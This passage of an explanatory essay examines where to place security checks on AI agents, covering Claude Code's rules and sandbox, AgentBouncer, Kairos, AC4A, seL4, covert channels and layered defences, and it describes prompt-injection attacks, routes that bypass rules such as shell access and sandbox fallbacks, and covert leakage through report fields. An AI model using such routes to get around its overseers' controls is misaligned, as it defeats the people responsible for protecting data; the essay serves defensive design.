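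They then used combinations of metrics to predict which files were vulnerable. Models that drew on all three types found more than 80 per cent of the vulnerable files and wrongly flagged fewer than 25 per cent of the neutral ones. Most flagged files can still be neutral, because vulnerable files are rare. In a project with 10,000 files, of which 140 are vulnerable, a model with exactly those rates would flag 112 vulnerable files and 2,465 neutral ones, so only about 4 per cent of the flagged files would be vulnerable. In one Firefox release, the model flagged about 2,640 files. The researchers calculate that an engineer who inspected one file a day would need more than seven years to get through them.

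Complexity metrics predicted vulnerable files less well than metrics of code churn or developer activity. In the kernel, none of the 100 models based on complexity alone met the researchers' target of finding 70 per cent of vulnerable files with fewer than 25 per cent false alarms. Models based on churn or developer activity met it more than half the time.

Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams (2010), in *Searching for a Needle in a Haystack*, studied Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code. They measured how closely various metrics followed the number of vulnerabilities in each compiled program file, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the metric and the number of vulnerabilities rank the files in the same order. The strongest correlation was 0.292, for how often engineers had edited the code. The correlation was 0.281 for total lines of code and 0.276 for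 total complexity. They describe all these effects as small.

Because vulnerabilities are rare, these correlations may look weaker than they are. Suppose 5 per cent of files had one vulnerability each and the rest had none. Even a metric that ranked every vulnerable file above every other file would have a correlation of only about 0.38, because it would also rank the remaining 95 per cent, which all tie at zero.

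When Zimmermann and colleagues combined all the metrics to predict which files were vulnerable, their models typically found only about one in five vulnerable files. Models that instead used the list of other components each file depended on typically found two in five. The researchers suggest that these dependencies indicate what a program does, such as connecting to the internet, and that some kinds of work carry more risk than others.

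### Code size and how hard people look

Longer files usually score higher on measures of complexity, and they also have more room for mistakes. If every line of code had the same 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a vulnerability, a file of 100 lines would have a 1 per cent chance of containing at least one, and a file of 5,000 lines would have a 39 per cent chance. Complexity would then seem to predict vulnerabilities even though every line was equally risky. In Windows Vista, total lines of code and total complexity had almost the same correlation with vulnerabilities, so these correlations don't show whether complexity adds risk beyond length.

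Shin and colleagues counted the lines of code that an inspector would have to read to find vulnerabilities. In Firefox, inspectors who followed the complexity models would have read between 7 per cent fewer and 3 per cent more lines than inspectors who chose files at random and found the same share of the vulnerabilities. The files that these models flagged therefore had at most about 8 per cent more known vulnerabilities per line than the code as a whole. With models that used code churn, developer activity or all three types of metric, inspectors would have read 16 to 42 per cent fewer lines.

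This weakens the claim that complicated code is much more dangerous than simple code of the same length. But if vulnerabilities increase with the amount of code, adding another large program to an agent still adds vulnerabilities on average.

The better results for churn are also hard to interpret. Frequent changes may introduce mistakes, but developers may also change a file often because its task is difficult or because people keep finding problems in it. Zimmermann and colleagues cite an earlier study of the Red Hat kernel, which found that a file was 16 times as likely to be vulnerable if at least nine developers had worked on it. This may be because having many developers makes code worse, or because more developers work on code that is important and exposed.

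Both studies could count only vulnerabilities that someone had found. Researchers and attackers have more reason to examine a component that strangers can reach over the internet than an obscure settings page, so the exposed component may have more known flaws even if both have the same total number. Of the 66 Vista vulnerabilities in a public database by April 2009, 46 could be exploited remotely. The data could also understate the harm complexity does, because flaws may be harder to find in complex code.

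The same uncertainty affects a company that checks a public vulnerability database before installing a connector for its agent. If the database lists no vulnerabilities for the connector, it may be well made, or it may have so few users that nobody has examined it. The company would learn more by finding out who has reviewed the code, how thoroughly, and how much of it has changed since.

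## Checks that every route must pass through

An administrator who can't list every route to the payroll file can still look for a point that all the routes share. On a single computer, the editor, the shell and the file-synchronization program must all go through the operating system to write to the file. A check there also applies to tools the administrator has forgotten and tools the agent gains later. The administrator no longer needs a complete list of tools, but must be right that no route bypasses the check.

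### Four places for a check

Programs use system calls to have the kernel, the core of the operating system, open files, start other programs and contact other computers. When a program opens a file, the kernel can check which account the program runs under, which file it is opening and whether it is requesting read or write access. The kernel has no information about the agent's task and no control over other computers. If the backup service runs on a separate file server, the kernel on the agent's machine handles only a network message, and the payroll file changes on that server.

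A check at the network exit uses a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent's computer and outside networks. The proxy can inspect the destination of each message, but it can inspect the content only if it decrypts the traffic, which also gives it access to every password and document that passes through. It can't check writes to local files, because they don't cross the network.

The remote service that holds the data can check each request, whichever program sent it. If the backup service refuses to restore the payroll file for the agent's account, it refuses whether the request comes from the agent's backup tool, a shell command or an old script. But if the agent logs in as the office manager, the service can't distinguish the agent from the manager. It also can't protect copies of the data saved elsewhere.

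The fourth place is the credential, the password or token that a program presents to a service. If the agent can't obtain a credential that permits changes to salaries, none of its routes through that service can change them.

| Place | What the check can use | What it misses | What must work correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| System calls | Account, file, reading or writing | The purpose of the access, changes on other computers | The kernel and the checking program |
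| Network exit | Destination, and content if decrypted | Changes to local files, the meaning of a permitted message | The proxy, and the block on traffic that avoids it |
| Service that owns the data | Account, record, requested operation | Who is using the account, copies kept elsewhere | The service's code and its list of rights |
| Credential | The rights attached to it | Misuse within those rights, other copies of the credential | Whatever issues and stores credentials |

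The last column lists parts of the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security policy to hold. Moving a check to a shared point still requires trust, but in a few components instead of every tool.

### Withholding the credential

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes how the web version of Claude Code keeps the GitHub login token out of the sandbox where the agent works. The agent uses git, a program that records versions of source code and sends them to services such as GitHub. Inside the sandbox, git has only a limited credential, which it presents to a proxy outside. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the requested operation, for example by confirming that git is sending code only to the branch the user chose. It then attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub. An attacker who takes over the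 sandbox therefore can't copy the token from it.

The payroll administrator could treat the backup service the same way. A proxy would hold the login that can restore any file, and the agent would hold a token that covers only ordinary documents. The proxy must check the token's limits on every request, or it becomes a confused deputy that uses its own rights to restore the payroll file for the agent.

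A capability design extends this idea to everything the agent uses. The agent starts with no access and can use a resource only after receiving a reference to it. To have the company's old name replaced, the office manager would give the agent the documents she wants changed, but not the payroll file. She wouldn't need to write or maintain a rule against editing that file. However, she would have to choose the documents, and if she saved time by handing over the whole folder, the agent could change salaries again.

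Withholding a credential works only if the agent can't find another copy. According to a June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands in Claude Code's sandbox could by default read files where other programs store their logins. They also inherited any credentials in the session's environment variables, which are values that a program passes to the programs it starts. Anthropic provides settings to block both.

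### What Claude Code's rules and sandbox cover

Anthropic's documentation describes controls at two of these levels in Claude Code. Permission rules apply to every tool, including the shell, the file tools, web fetching and the tools of MCP servers. The one exception is that a rule can't block the tool for ending a conversation while any other tool remains. The sandbox applies to commands from the Bash, PowerShell and Monitor tools, and to the processes those commands start.

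The rules therefore cover more tools, but the sandbox controls more of what a shell command does. Suppose the administrator writes a rule that denies edits to the payroll file by its path. The harness applies this rule to the built-in editing tools, to file commands it recognizes in the shell, and to files into which a command redirects its output. It doesn't apply the rule when the shell starts a program that opens the file itself. If the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds the denied path to the sandbox's configuration, and the operating system blocks that program from editing the file.

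The sandbox alone would not have protected the file. In the June version, sandboxed commands could write anywhere in the working folder by default, and the payroll file is in that folder. Anthropic says the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks don't run in the sandbox.

| What tries to change the payroll file | Does a rule on the file's path apply? | Does the shell sandbox apply? |
|---|---|---|
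| Built-in editing tool | Yes | No |
| Shell command that the harness recognizes | Yes | Yes |
| Other program started from the shell | No | Yes |
| Local MCP server | No, but a rule can deny its tools | No |
| Hook | No | No |
| Backup service on another computer | No, but a rule can deny the tool that calls it | No |

The administrator needs both controls to cover the first three rows, and something else for the rest. Anthropic also offers ways to run all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine, so that one boundary surrounds the file tools, the shell, local MCP servers and hooks. A container is an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* states that the shell sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended runs. Even a boundary around everything on the computer wouldn't cover the last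 row, because the backup service must do its own checking.

Turning on the sandbox can also weaken the approval requirement. An administrator can normally require approval for every shell command, but the sandbox's default setting drops that requirement for sandboxed commands outside planning mode, because the sandbox is meant to replace it. Anthropic notes that shell commands may then change files inside the permitted area without a prompt, even where the editing tools would have required one. An administrator who relied on the prompt to protect the payroll file would lose that protection by turning on the sandbox, unless he had also denied access to the file's path.

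Other defaults let commands run without the sandbox so that work can continue. In the June version, if the sandbox couldn't start, Claude Code displayed a warning and ran commands without it. If a command failed because of the sandbox, the agent could ask the user to approve running it outside the sandbox. Administrators can turn off both behaviours.

The sandbox also stops shell commands from rewriting Claude Code's own settings files, which helps protect the rules from tampering. But in set-ups without centrally managed settings or a business login, a user-installed extension can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, so a company that relies on the rule must also trust the extension.

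### AgentBouncer and system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks a coding agent's system calls. When a tool tries to access a file, start a program, manage a process or use the network, the Linux kernel holds the call until AgentBouncer allows or refuses it. AgentBouncer runs outside the tools' container, so the tools can't switch it off.

A simple program can make thousands of system calls, so AgentBouncer handles most of them with stored decisions. It looks first for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a list of 60 kinds of permitted access, then for an earlier permission that covered a whole folder or website. It asks a language model only if all three checks fail. The model receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason and the requested access, and judges whether the access is necessary and whether it is safe. It should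 refuse anything unsafe, however necessary, and should require more certainty about safety when the need is less clear.

In an average task without an attack, only 7.8 of 28,167 decisions went to the model. Joos and Pradel calculate that sending nearly all of them to the model would have taken more than a day and cost about $13 per task.

The test used 85 harmful goals, such as deleting a system file or sending private data to an outside server. It combined each goal with four ways of reaching the agent: an instruction in the task, a tool that did more than its description stated, a planted script with an instruction to run it, and a code repository whose tests carried out the attack. Each of the resulting 340 attacks was paired with a real programming task from the SWE-bench Verified collection.

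AgentBouncer was compared with several other defences. AgentSpec applies fixed rules to each tool call. In another set-up, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, judged each call. AgentSentinel monitors operating system events but reacts only after they occur, by stopping the process responsible.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 71.5% |
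| AgentSpec | 28.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama Guard on tool calls | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| AgentSentinel | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.6% | 72.9% |

With AgentBouncer, 36 of the 340 attacks succeeded, compared with 338 when the agent ran unsupervised. The small differences in the share of tasks completed mean little, because one task out of 85 is about 1.2 percentage points. A typical task took 108 seconds, up from 60, and cost $0.0036 (38 per cent) more.

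The deceptive tools provide the clearest evidence about where to put a check. A call to one of these tools looked ordinary, but the harm happened inside the tool. These attacks succeeded 89 per cent of the time against AgentSpec and 7 per cent against AgentBouncer. In 24 other attacks, AgentSentinel stopped the process too late, and the full damage occurred.

The result depends on more than the kernel, because Joos and Pradel assume that the installed system programs, the agent's harness and the company that provides the model can be trusted. The model that judges requests also reads the user's task, where an attacker may have placed text. Attacks that used the task description succeeded 14 per cent of the time, twice the rate of other attacks, although most of the successful ones were not clearly harmful. Joos and Pradel tested only one agent, and adapted some of the competing defences to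 it themselves.

AgentBouncer also accepts fixed refusals, which override its list of permissions, so the administrator could refuse all writes to the payroll file without relying on the model's judgement. If he left the decision to the model, an instruction to replace the company's name "in every document" might make a write to the file look necessary.

### Kairos and everything that leaves the machine

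AgentBouncer must decide on each system call as it arrives. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) argue that this is often too early, because the first step of an attack may look exactly like ordinary work. Their example is a guide on a website that persuades an agent to install a small program in a code repository. Legitimate projects do this too, so the attack becomes apparent only when the program later tries to send away a private key.

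Kairos runs an unmodified agent inside a microVM, a lightweight virtual machine. The agent can change things outside the microVM only through three channels, which handle files, network traffic and the user's terminal. A script the agent wrote and a built-in tool produce the same kinds of event in these channels, so Kairos doesn't need to know which tools the agent has.

The operator writes a policy that lists trusted sources of information, sensitive data and the destinations that may receive it. For each change the agent tries to make, Kairos takes one of three actions:

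- It refuses the change if an explicit rule forbids it.
- It releases the change if the values that steer it, such as a recipient's address, come from a trusted source, and any sensitive data is cleared for that destination.
- Otherwise it defers the decision.

A deferred file change goes into a temporary copy that only the agent can see, while a deferred message waits at the proxy and the agent receives a stand-in reply. The agent keeps working, and before the change or message takes effect, a person or a separate language model reviews it together with what the agent did next and either releases or discards it. Requests that fetch a page can't wait, because the agent needs the answer, so the reviewer decides on those immediately.

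Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on three collections of simulated tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent reads. AgentDojo has 97 tasks and 629 attacks. AgentDyn has 560 attacks and 60 tasks, which are more open-ended than AgentDojo's. AutoDojo has 389 attacks, which a language model rewrites over six rounds to get past the defence.

| Collection | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | With Kairos | Tasks completed without a defence | With Kairos |
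|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The last two columns cover runs without attacks. During attacks on AgentDyn, the share of tasks completed fell from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. Hempel and colleagues attribute the drop to later steps that depended on held changes. Tasks with one held change kept 90 per cent of their success rate, while those with two or more kept 62 per cent.

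These figures measure how well Kairos makes decisions, not how well the boundary around the microVM holds. The tools in all three collections are simulated in memory, so nothing crosses a real boundary. The researchers connected Kairos through an adapter that turned each simulated tool call into an event and gave Kairos the tool's name and arguments. These are more informative than the file operations and network requests Kairos would receive in real use. The researchers ran each configuration once, and the no-defence figures for AgentDyn and AutoDojo come from earlier publications.

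In separate measurements, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request. With the reviewing model, the system processed 17.7 per cent more text in ordinary runs and 33.6 per cent more under attack.

Hempel and colleagues claim that if the virtual machine, the monitor and the host computer work correctly, nothing leaves without passing the monitor, even if the agent is entirely hostile. They make a weaker claim about whether the monitor releases the right changes, which depends on the policy and the reviewer. In the AutoDojo attacks that still succeeded, the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the reviewer treated the attacker's text in that document as the user's own request.

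### AC4A and permissions on the data itself

Kairos makes the location of a check independent of the agent's tools, and *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) does the same for the wording of a permission. Each permission names a resource, such as a month in a calendar, and an action, such as reading. The same permission applies whether the agent uses the calendar's programming interface or opens its web page in a browser.

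Each application supplies a description of its resources as a tree, in which a year contains months and a month contains days. It also supplies a function that works out which permissions a request needs. AC4A then subtracts whatever the user has granted:

Remaining = Need − Grant₁ − Grant₂ − …

AC4A subtracts the agent's permissions from what the request needs, and allows the request only if nothing remains for any of its actions. If an agent has permission to read June 2026 and asks to read June and July, July remains, so AC4A refuses. On a web page, AC4A hides the elements the agent lacks permission for before the agent can view the page.

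Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this with a game of noughts and crosses and with a flight booking that involved a calendar, a travel website and a payment wallet. With permission only to read June in the calendar, the agent could view that month but not July, and it couldn't add an event on 29 June. They didn't measure how many attacks AC4A stops, how many tasks it prevents or how much time it adds, so it can't be ranked against AgentBouncer and Kairos.

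AC4A relies on the application to declare correctly what each request does. Suppose the office defines salaries as a resource and doesn't let the agent write to them. If the backup service declares that a restoration only reads backups, AC4A will still let the agent restore the payroll file. The permission would be correct, but the application would have failed to declare that restoring the file is another way to write to the salaries.

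Web pages are especially hard to describe because their layout changes. Any element the description doesn't mention stays visible by default. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these descriptions the most important practical limitation. Permissions also last until someone removes them, so an agent given permission to change one event on a particular day could later delete another event on that day.

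### The purpose of a write

A salary correction from the payroll department and a mistaken change by the agent can produce almost identical system calls, which open the payroll file and write a few numbers to it. The company's policy depends on whether those numbers match what the payroll department last entered, and the kernel doesn't have that information.

AgentBouncer had this difficulty with a file of commands that runs whenever a user opens a shell. Programming tasks sometimes require a change to that file, but an attacker can use it to run harmful code later. The judging model could see that a program was trying to write to the file, but not the content, and 5 of 20 such attacks succeeded. Joos and Pradel suggest showing the model the content. That would help when the content is recognizably harmful, but less with an error such as a wrong salary, which can look correct.

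A check closer to the application can use better information. The payroll program can identify who made an entry and compare the entry with an approved form, but only for changes made through the program. Hempel and colleagues therefore regard checks on tools and checks at the machine's boundary as complementary.

For the payroll file, the operating system could refuse writes from every account except the payroll program's, regardless of their purpose. The payroll program would then check whether each change had a matching form. The operating system's simple rule ensures that the payroll program's more informed check always runs, provided that the backup service also goes through the payroll program or refuses to handle the file.

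### The confinement problem

A shared check can also fail because data leaves through a channel it allows. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who wants to run someone else's program on private data without letting the program pass that data to the program's owner. Blocking the program from writing files and sending messages isn't enough, because the owner has to receive a bill for the service, and the program could encode some of the customer's data in the amount. Lampson thought restricting the form of the bill could limit such a leak to a small number of bits.

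He also identified covert channels. For example, a program might make the computer alternately busy and idle while an accomplice's program measures how fast its own work runs.

Even a very small amount of data can matter. Suppose the office agent may send a supplier a report with a reference number from 0 to 999. If the agent chooses the number, it can convey any salary below 100,000 rounded down to the nearest hundred, since there are 1,000 such values. The report would pass the proxy's checks because the recipient is permitted and the report looks ordinary. The company could prevent this leak by having another program assign the number, but it would have to do something similar for every part of the report that the agent controls.

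Anthropic warns that an agent may be able to send private data through Claude Code's built-in network proxy if the user permits a broad site such as GitHub, where anyone can store files. The proxy allows or blocks connections based on the destination's name and doesn't inspect encrypted content. AgentBouncer's proxy decrypts web traffic, which helped in the experiments. In 100 attacks that used the network, AgentBouncer wrongly classified the connection as safe twice, compared with 32 times for AgentSentinel, which couldn't inspect the page's address or the request's content.

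Decryption helps only if the proxy or its reviewer can recognize the data. Kairos detects sensitive values by matching text, so it can miss a salary that the agent has rewritten in another form. Hempel and colleagues don't include preventing this kind of deliberate disguise in their goals for authorization, and they don't study covert channels at all. Kairos also lets the agent send data to its model provider without review, because the agent couldn't work otherwise. If the agent reads the salaries, they go to that provider, and the user has to trust it with them.

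### When strict rules stop the work

One response to these difficulties is to refuse everything that the policy doesn't clearly allow. Both research teams tested this by removing the model that reviews doubtful requests. AgentBouncer then stopped all 340 attacks, but the agent completed only 8.2 per cent of its tasks, down from 72.9 per cent. The agent could no longer write its changes to the repository, and it succeeded only when it submitted a solution without writing to it.

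When there was no attack, the strict version of Kairos completed 42.7 per cent of AgentDojo tasks, about half the usual share. It stopped no more attacks than the normal version, apart from differences that could be due to chance. On this test, the reviewer restored many lost tasks without measurably reducing security.

To compare defences, Hempel and colleagues multiply the share of tasks completed without an attack by the share of attacks that fail. An undefended agent on AgentDojo scores:

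82.7 × (1 − 0.470) = 43.8

The strict version of Kairos would score at most 42.7, even if it stopped every attack. That would rank it slightly below no defence and well below normal Kairos, which scores 82.8. A company whose agent handles salaries might reasonably disagree with that ranking, because an employee can finish a task the agent can't, perhaps in half an hour, but nobody can recall a leaked salary list.

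A strict rule also disrupts much less work when it is narrow. The strict version of AgentBouncer failed because its 60 permissions had to cover every possible programming task. Blocking writes to one payroll file affects few of the office agent's duties. Joos and Pradel accept that fixed rules may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. The administrator can often separate a small set of valuable files from the rest of the agent's work.

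### seL4 and the cost of proof

All of these designs depend on a kernel or virtual machine that works correctly. Anderson wanted the reference monitor to be small enough to verify, and engineers have taken that requirement as far as a machine-checked proof. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, reported a proof that the C code of seL4, a capability-based kernel, behaves as its specification requires. The proof rules out, for example, crashes in that code and writes beyond the memory set aside for a piece of data.

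The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. Its proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years. Eleven of those person-years went into seL4 itself, and the rest went into reusable methods and tools. Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the main verification began, and verification found another 144.

At a rate of 11 person-years for 8,700 lines, verifying a program of one million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to length. The Linux kernel, on which AgentBouncer relies, has tens of millions of lines. seL4 stays small by leaving most services, such as file systems and network software, to ordinary programs outside the kernel. If a policy depends on one of those programs, the company has to trust that program or verify it too.

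The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted on those processors. Murray and colleagues proved in 2013 that a suitably configured seL4 system also prevents unwanted flows of information, but their result doesn't cover channels that depend on timing, such as Lampson's example of a program that signals by slowing down the computer.

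Even a perfect kernel only enforces the access rights it is given. If the backup service holds a capability to write to the payroll file and restores old copies for anyone who asks, seL4 will correctly allow the service to overwrite the file.

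## What flawed layers are still worth

Few companies run their agents on a kernel with a machine-checked proof. Defenders of partial controls point out that power stations, hospitals and computer networks also have flaws but mostly work, because several imperfect defences stand between a flaw and a disaster. The best-known accounts of how this happens come from studies of accidents in industry and medicine.

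### How faulty systems stay safe

In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) examines nuclear plants, chemical works, ships and air traffic control, and describes two properties that make a system prone to accidents. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators can't see. The other is tight coupling, meaning that there is so little slack that trouble in one part spreads before anyone can stop it.

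In one of Perrow's examples, an oil tanker on the Mississippi scraped a sunken wreck that some charts showed in the wrong place. The gash happened to be next to the pump room. Oil leaked into that room, passed through a seal around a shaft into the engine room, evaporated in the heat and exploded. No designer had intended these parts of the ship to interact this way. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable in a system with both properties, not because they happen often.

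In *How Complex Systems Fail*, the physician Cook says he thinks complex systems always contain flaws, because removing them all would cost too much and people can't easily tell in advance which ones will matter. The systems keep working because a catastrophe happens only when several small failures coincide, and because the people who run them notice trouble and adapt.

The payroll office has three such defences. The agent usually follows instructions, the office manager reads its summary of what it changed, and the payroll clerk would probably notice if the monthly total rose by thousands. None of these is reliable alone, but a wrong salary reaches someone's bank account only if they all fail.

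However, Cook's argument depends on each flaw being too small to cause a disaster by itself. The open shell is enough by itself to change the payroll file, but not to get a wrong salary paid, because the clerk may still catch the error. The argument therefore supports living with the gap in the editor rule if other defences cover the shell route, since the editor rule gives no protection there.

Perrow's work also gives little support for adding more layers. He cites an editor of the journal *Nuclear Safety* who found that engineers often add components to prevent several parts from failing at once, and that the added complexity then causes such failures. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, give an example from the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke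 off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues nevertheless think Perrow is too pessimistic, because redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. They rank redundancy and added protection systems among the least effective and most costly ways to make a system safe. They prefer to remove the hazard, simplify the design or separate its parts, as air traffic controllers do when they divide the sky into sectors and limit how aircraft pass from one to the next. They also point out that a ship can carry lifeboats without anyone predicting every way it might sink.

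The administrator could follow this advice by moving the payroll file out of the agent's folder, which would remove the hazard for most of the agent's work. In case that failed, he could also keep a copy of the salaries on a machine that neither the agent nor the backup service can write to. The payroll department could then compare the file with that copy before each payday, even if he had missed some routes to the file.

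Some advice from accident research transfers badly to access controls. Perrow lists alternative methods of reaching a goal as a helpful feature of loosely coupled systems, because people can switch methods when the usual one fails. An agent with an editor, a shell and a backup service has such alternatives. They help it finish its work when a tool breaks, but they also let it change the payroll file when the administrator has blocked the editor.

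### Unknown defects and known routes

All systems have flaws, but some flaws are less likely to be exploited than others. Suppose the administrator limits the agent's account so that the operating system refuses its writes to the payroll file. The kernel may contain a defect that would let a program get past this check, but the chance that someone finds and uses such a defect this year might be only 2 per cent. The shell route around the editor rule, by contrast, certainly exists.

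The kernel's developers would fix the defect after someone exploited it, but nobody would fix the shell, because it worked as intended. A program that exploits a kernel defect may also behave oddly enough for monitoring software to notice, while a write from the shell looks like normal activity.

Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* explains that Perrow similarly separates system accidents from component failures by whether the designers anticipated how the failures would interact. An administrator who knows about the shell and leaves it open can't call the result an unforeseeable accident.

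A defect can move from one category to the other when someone publishes it, because it is then a known route on every computer that hasn't been patched. Littlewood and Strigini (2004) note in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until somebody fixes it. Against an attacker who reads security bulletins, an account limit on a computer that hasn't been updated in two years may be little better than the editor rule.

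### Layers that fail together

Littlewood and Strigini studied how much protection a second layer adds. They came from reliability engineering, where people routinely use probabilities. They argue that probability also applies to security, even though attackers act deliberately and not at random, because a system's owner still doesn't know when the next new attack will come or whether it will work. Probability is a way to reason about that uncertainty, even when the numbers are rough.

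If two layers each fail 10 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail 1 per cent of the time. Littlewood and Strigini say claims of independence are hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. Whatever makes a bypass attempt hard for one layer to stop often makes it hard for the other.

Suppose that 90 per cent of attempts are simple and get past each layer with probability 0.01, while the other 10 per cent are difficult and get past each layer with probability 0.91. Each layer still fails 10 per cent of the time on average:

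0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91 = 0.10

But even if the layers fail independently on any one attempt, they fail together far more than 1 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91² = 0.083

The second layer reduced the failure rate from 10 per cent to 8.3 per cent. Nearly all the difficult attempts that get past the first layer also get past the second.

Littlewood and Strigini give the general equation for two layers A and B:

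P(both fail) = Q_A × Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the probability that layer A fails on a particular attack, and Q_A is the average of θ_A over all attacks, weighted by how often each occurs. θ_B and Q_B are the same for layer B. The covariance, cov, is positive if the two layers tend to fail on the same attacks, zero if there is no such tendency, and negative if each tends to be strong where the other is weak. In the example, the covariance is about 0.073, roughly seven times the product, which is 0.01. They report that the covariance was also much larger than the product in some experiments with software.

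The covariance can also make a pair better than independent layers. The table combines the same first layer, which lets through 1 per cent of simple attempts and 91 per cent of difficult ones, with four invented second layers.

| Second layer | Simple attempts it misses | Difficult attempts it misses | Misses overall | Both layers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good at everything | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1.0% |
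| Same weakness as the first | 1% | 91% | 10% | 8.3% |
| Strong where the first is weak | 11% | 1% | 10% | 0.19% |
| Strong where the first is weak, but worse overall | 22% | 2% | 20% | 0.38% |

The layer in the last row fails twice as often as the one with the shared weakness, but the pair it belongs to lets through less than a twentieth as many attempts as the other layer's pair. Littlewood and Strigini therefore warn against choosing two layers just because they have the best individual scores. They recommend "tailored diversity", in which each layer is especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others.

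To do this, an administrator needs results for each kind of attack, not one average. These results also limit how often both layers can fail together, even if their failures aren't independent. For any one kind of attack, the two layers can't fail together more often than the better one fails alone. In the third row, the better layer for each kind of attempt, simple or difficult, misses 1 per cent, so the pair can't miss more than 1 per cent overall. The same calculation for the layers with a shared weakness gives a limit of 10 per cent, which is no better than one layer.

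A company might use two language models to review its agent's requests. If both were trained on similar text, a document that misleads one may well mislead the other. It would be better to combine one model with a fixed rule that blocks all writes to the payroll file, because no wording in a document can change the rule. The model could review requests that the rule doesn't cover.

Adding layers doesn't solve the problem if they share a weakness. A third layer like the first two would reduce the failure rate from 8.3 to 7.5 per cent, and ten such layers would still let through 3.9 per cent. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, argues that one very strong layer is better when a capable adversary may get past any number of weak ones with little extra effort. A commenter objects that engineers use several barriers because even a great barrier sometimes fails, not as an excuse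 for weak ones. OscarD answers that budgets are limited, so money spent on a fifth weak layer can't be used to strengthen the best one.

How much protection a duplicate defence adds depends on the attack. The internet has 13 root name servers, which computers use to look up addresses, and the service needs only one of them working. Littlewood and Strigini explain that destroying all the buildings would take nearly 13 times the effort of destroying one, but exploiting a defect in software that all the servers shared would take hardly more effort than attacking one server. If damage to one server could spread errors to the others, having 13 would give the attacker more places to start.

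These calculations also assume that every attempt meets both layers, but a layer helps only on the routes that pass through it. Suppose 30 per cent of attempts to change the payroll file go through the shell, which has no check, and the rest go through the editor, which has two independent layers that each miss 10 per cent. The share of attempts that succeed is:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.307

With only one layer on the editor it would be 37 per cent, and with a hundred it would still be 30 per cent. An administrator who already has one check on the editor would do much better to work on the shell next.

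### Repeated attempts and alarms

Even a control with a 1 per cent failure rate is likely to fail if an agent can try enough times. If each try independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99^n, which is 10 per cent after 10 tries, 63 per cent after 100 and 99 per cent after 500.

Tries are often not independent. A fixed rule that refuses an edit to the payroll file will refuse the same edit every time. Littlewood and Strigini note that a program that fails under certain conditions will likewise fail whenever those conditions recur, until someone removes the fault. So an agent that has found a working route can almost certainly use it again. The formula fits better when a language model or a tired employee reviews the requests, because either may answer the same request differently on another day.

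The formula also assumes that nobody intervenes. Suppose that after each failed try there is a probability d that someone notices and stops the agent. If p is the chance that a try succeeds, the chance that the agent ever succeeds is:

p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that a failed try gets the agent stopped | Chance that it ever succeeds when p = 1% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100%, given unlimited tries |
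| 1% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 2% |

The layer blocks 99 per cent of tries in every row, but its value varies widely because the alarm determines how many tries the agent gets. A limit on tries has a similar effect. An agent that loses access after three refusals has about a 3 per cent chance of success, compared with 63 per cent after 100 tries.

The editor rule can therefore be useful as an alarm even though the agent can still change the payroll file through the shell. If the harness messages the office manager whenever it refuses an edit to the file, she can check the file before payday, provided she reads the message. This works only if the agent tries the editor first, because using the shell directly doesn't trigger the alarm.

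Each added alarm also produces false reports. If the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and an alarm wrongly reports 1 per cent of them, the office manager receives 20 false reports a day and may stop reading them. An alarm on one file that the agent never has a good reason to change should produce far fewer.

Delay is valuable when people can use the time. A wrong salary in the file does no financial harm until payday, so the company may have three weeks to find and correct it. In Perrow's terms, the file and the payment are loosely coupled. If the agent reads the salaries and sends them to a stranger, the harm is immediate and nobody can undo it. A partial control with a good alarm may therefore be enough to protect the payroll file from changes, but not to keep its contents secret.

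### What Microsoft promises to repair

Microsoft's policy for Windows distinguishes dependable separations from helpful obstacles. Warfield, of the company's Security Response Center, announced the first version of its criteria in 2018 so that researchers would know which kinds of reported vulnerability the company intends to fix with a security update.

Microsoft asks whether a reported vulnerability violates the goal of a security boundary or security feature that the company has promised to maintain, and whether it is severe enough. If both answers are yes, Microsoft intends to release an update or guidance. Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change for a later version of Windows.

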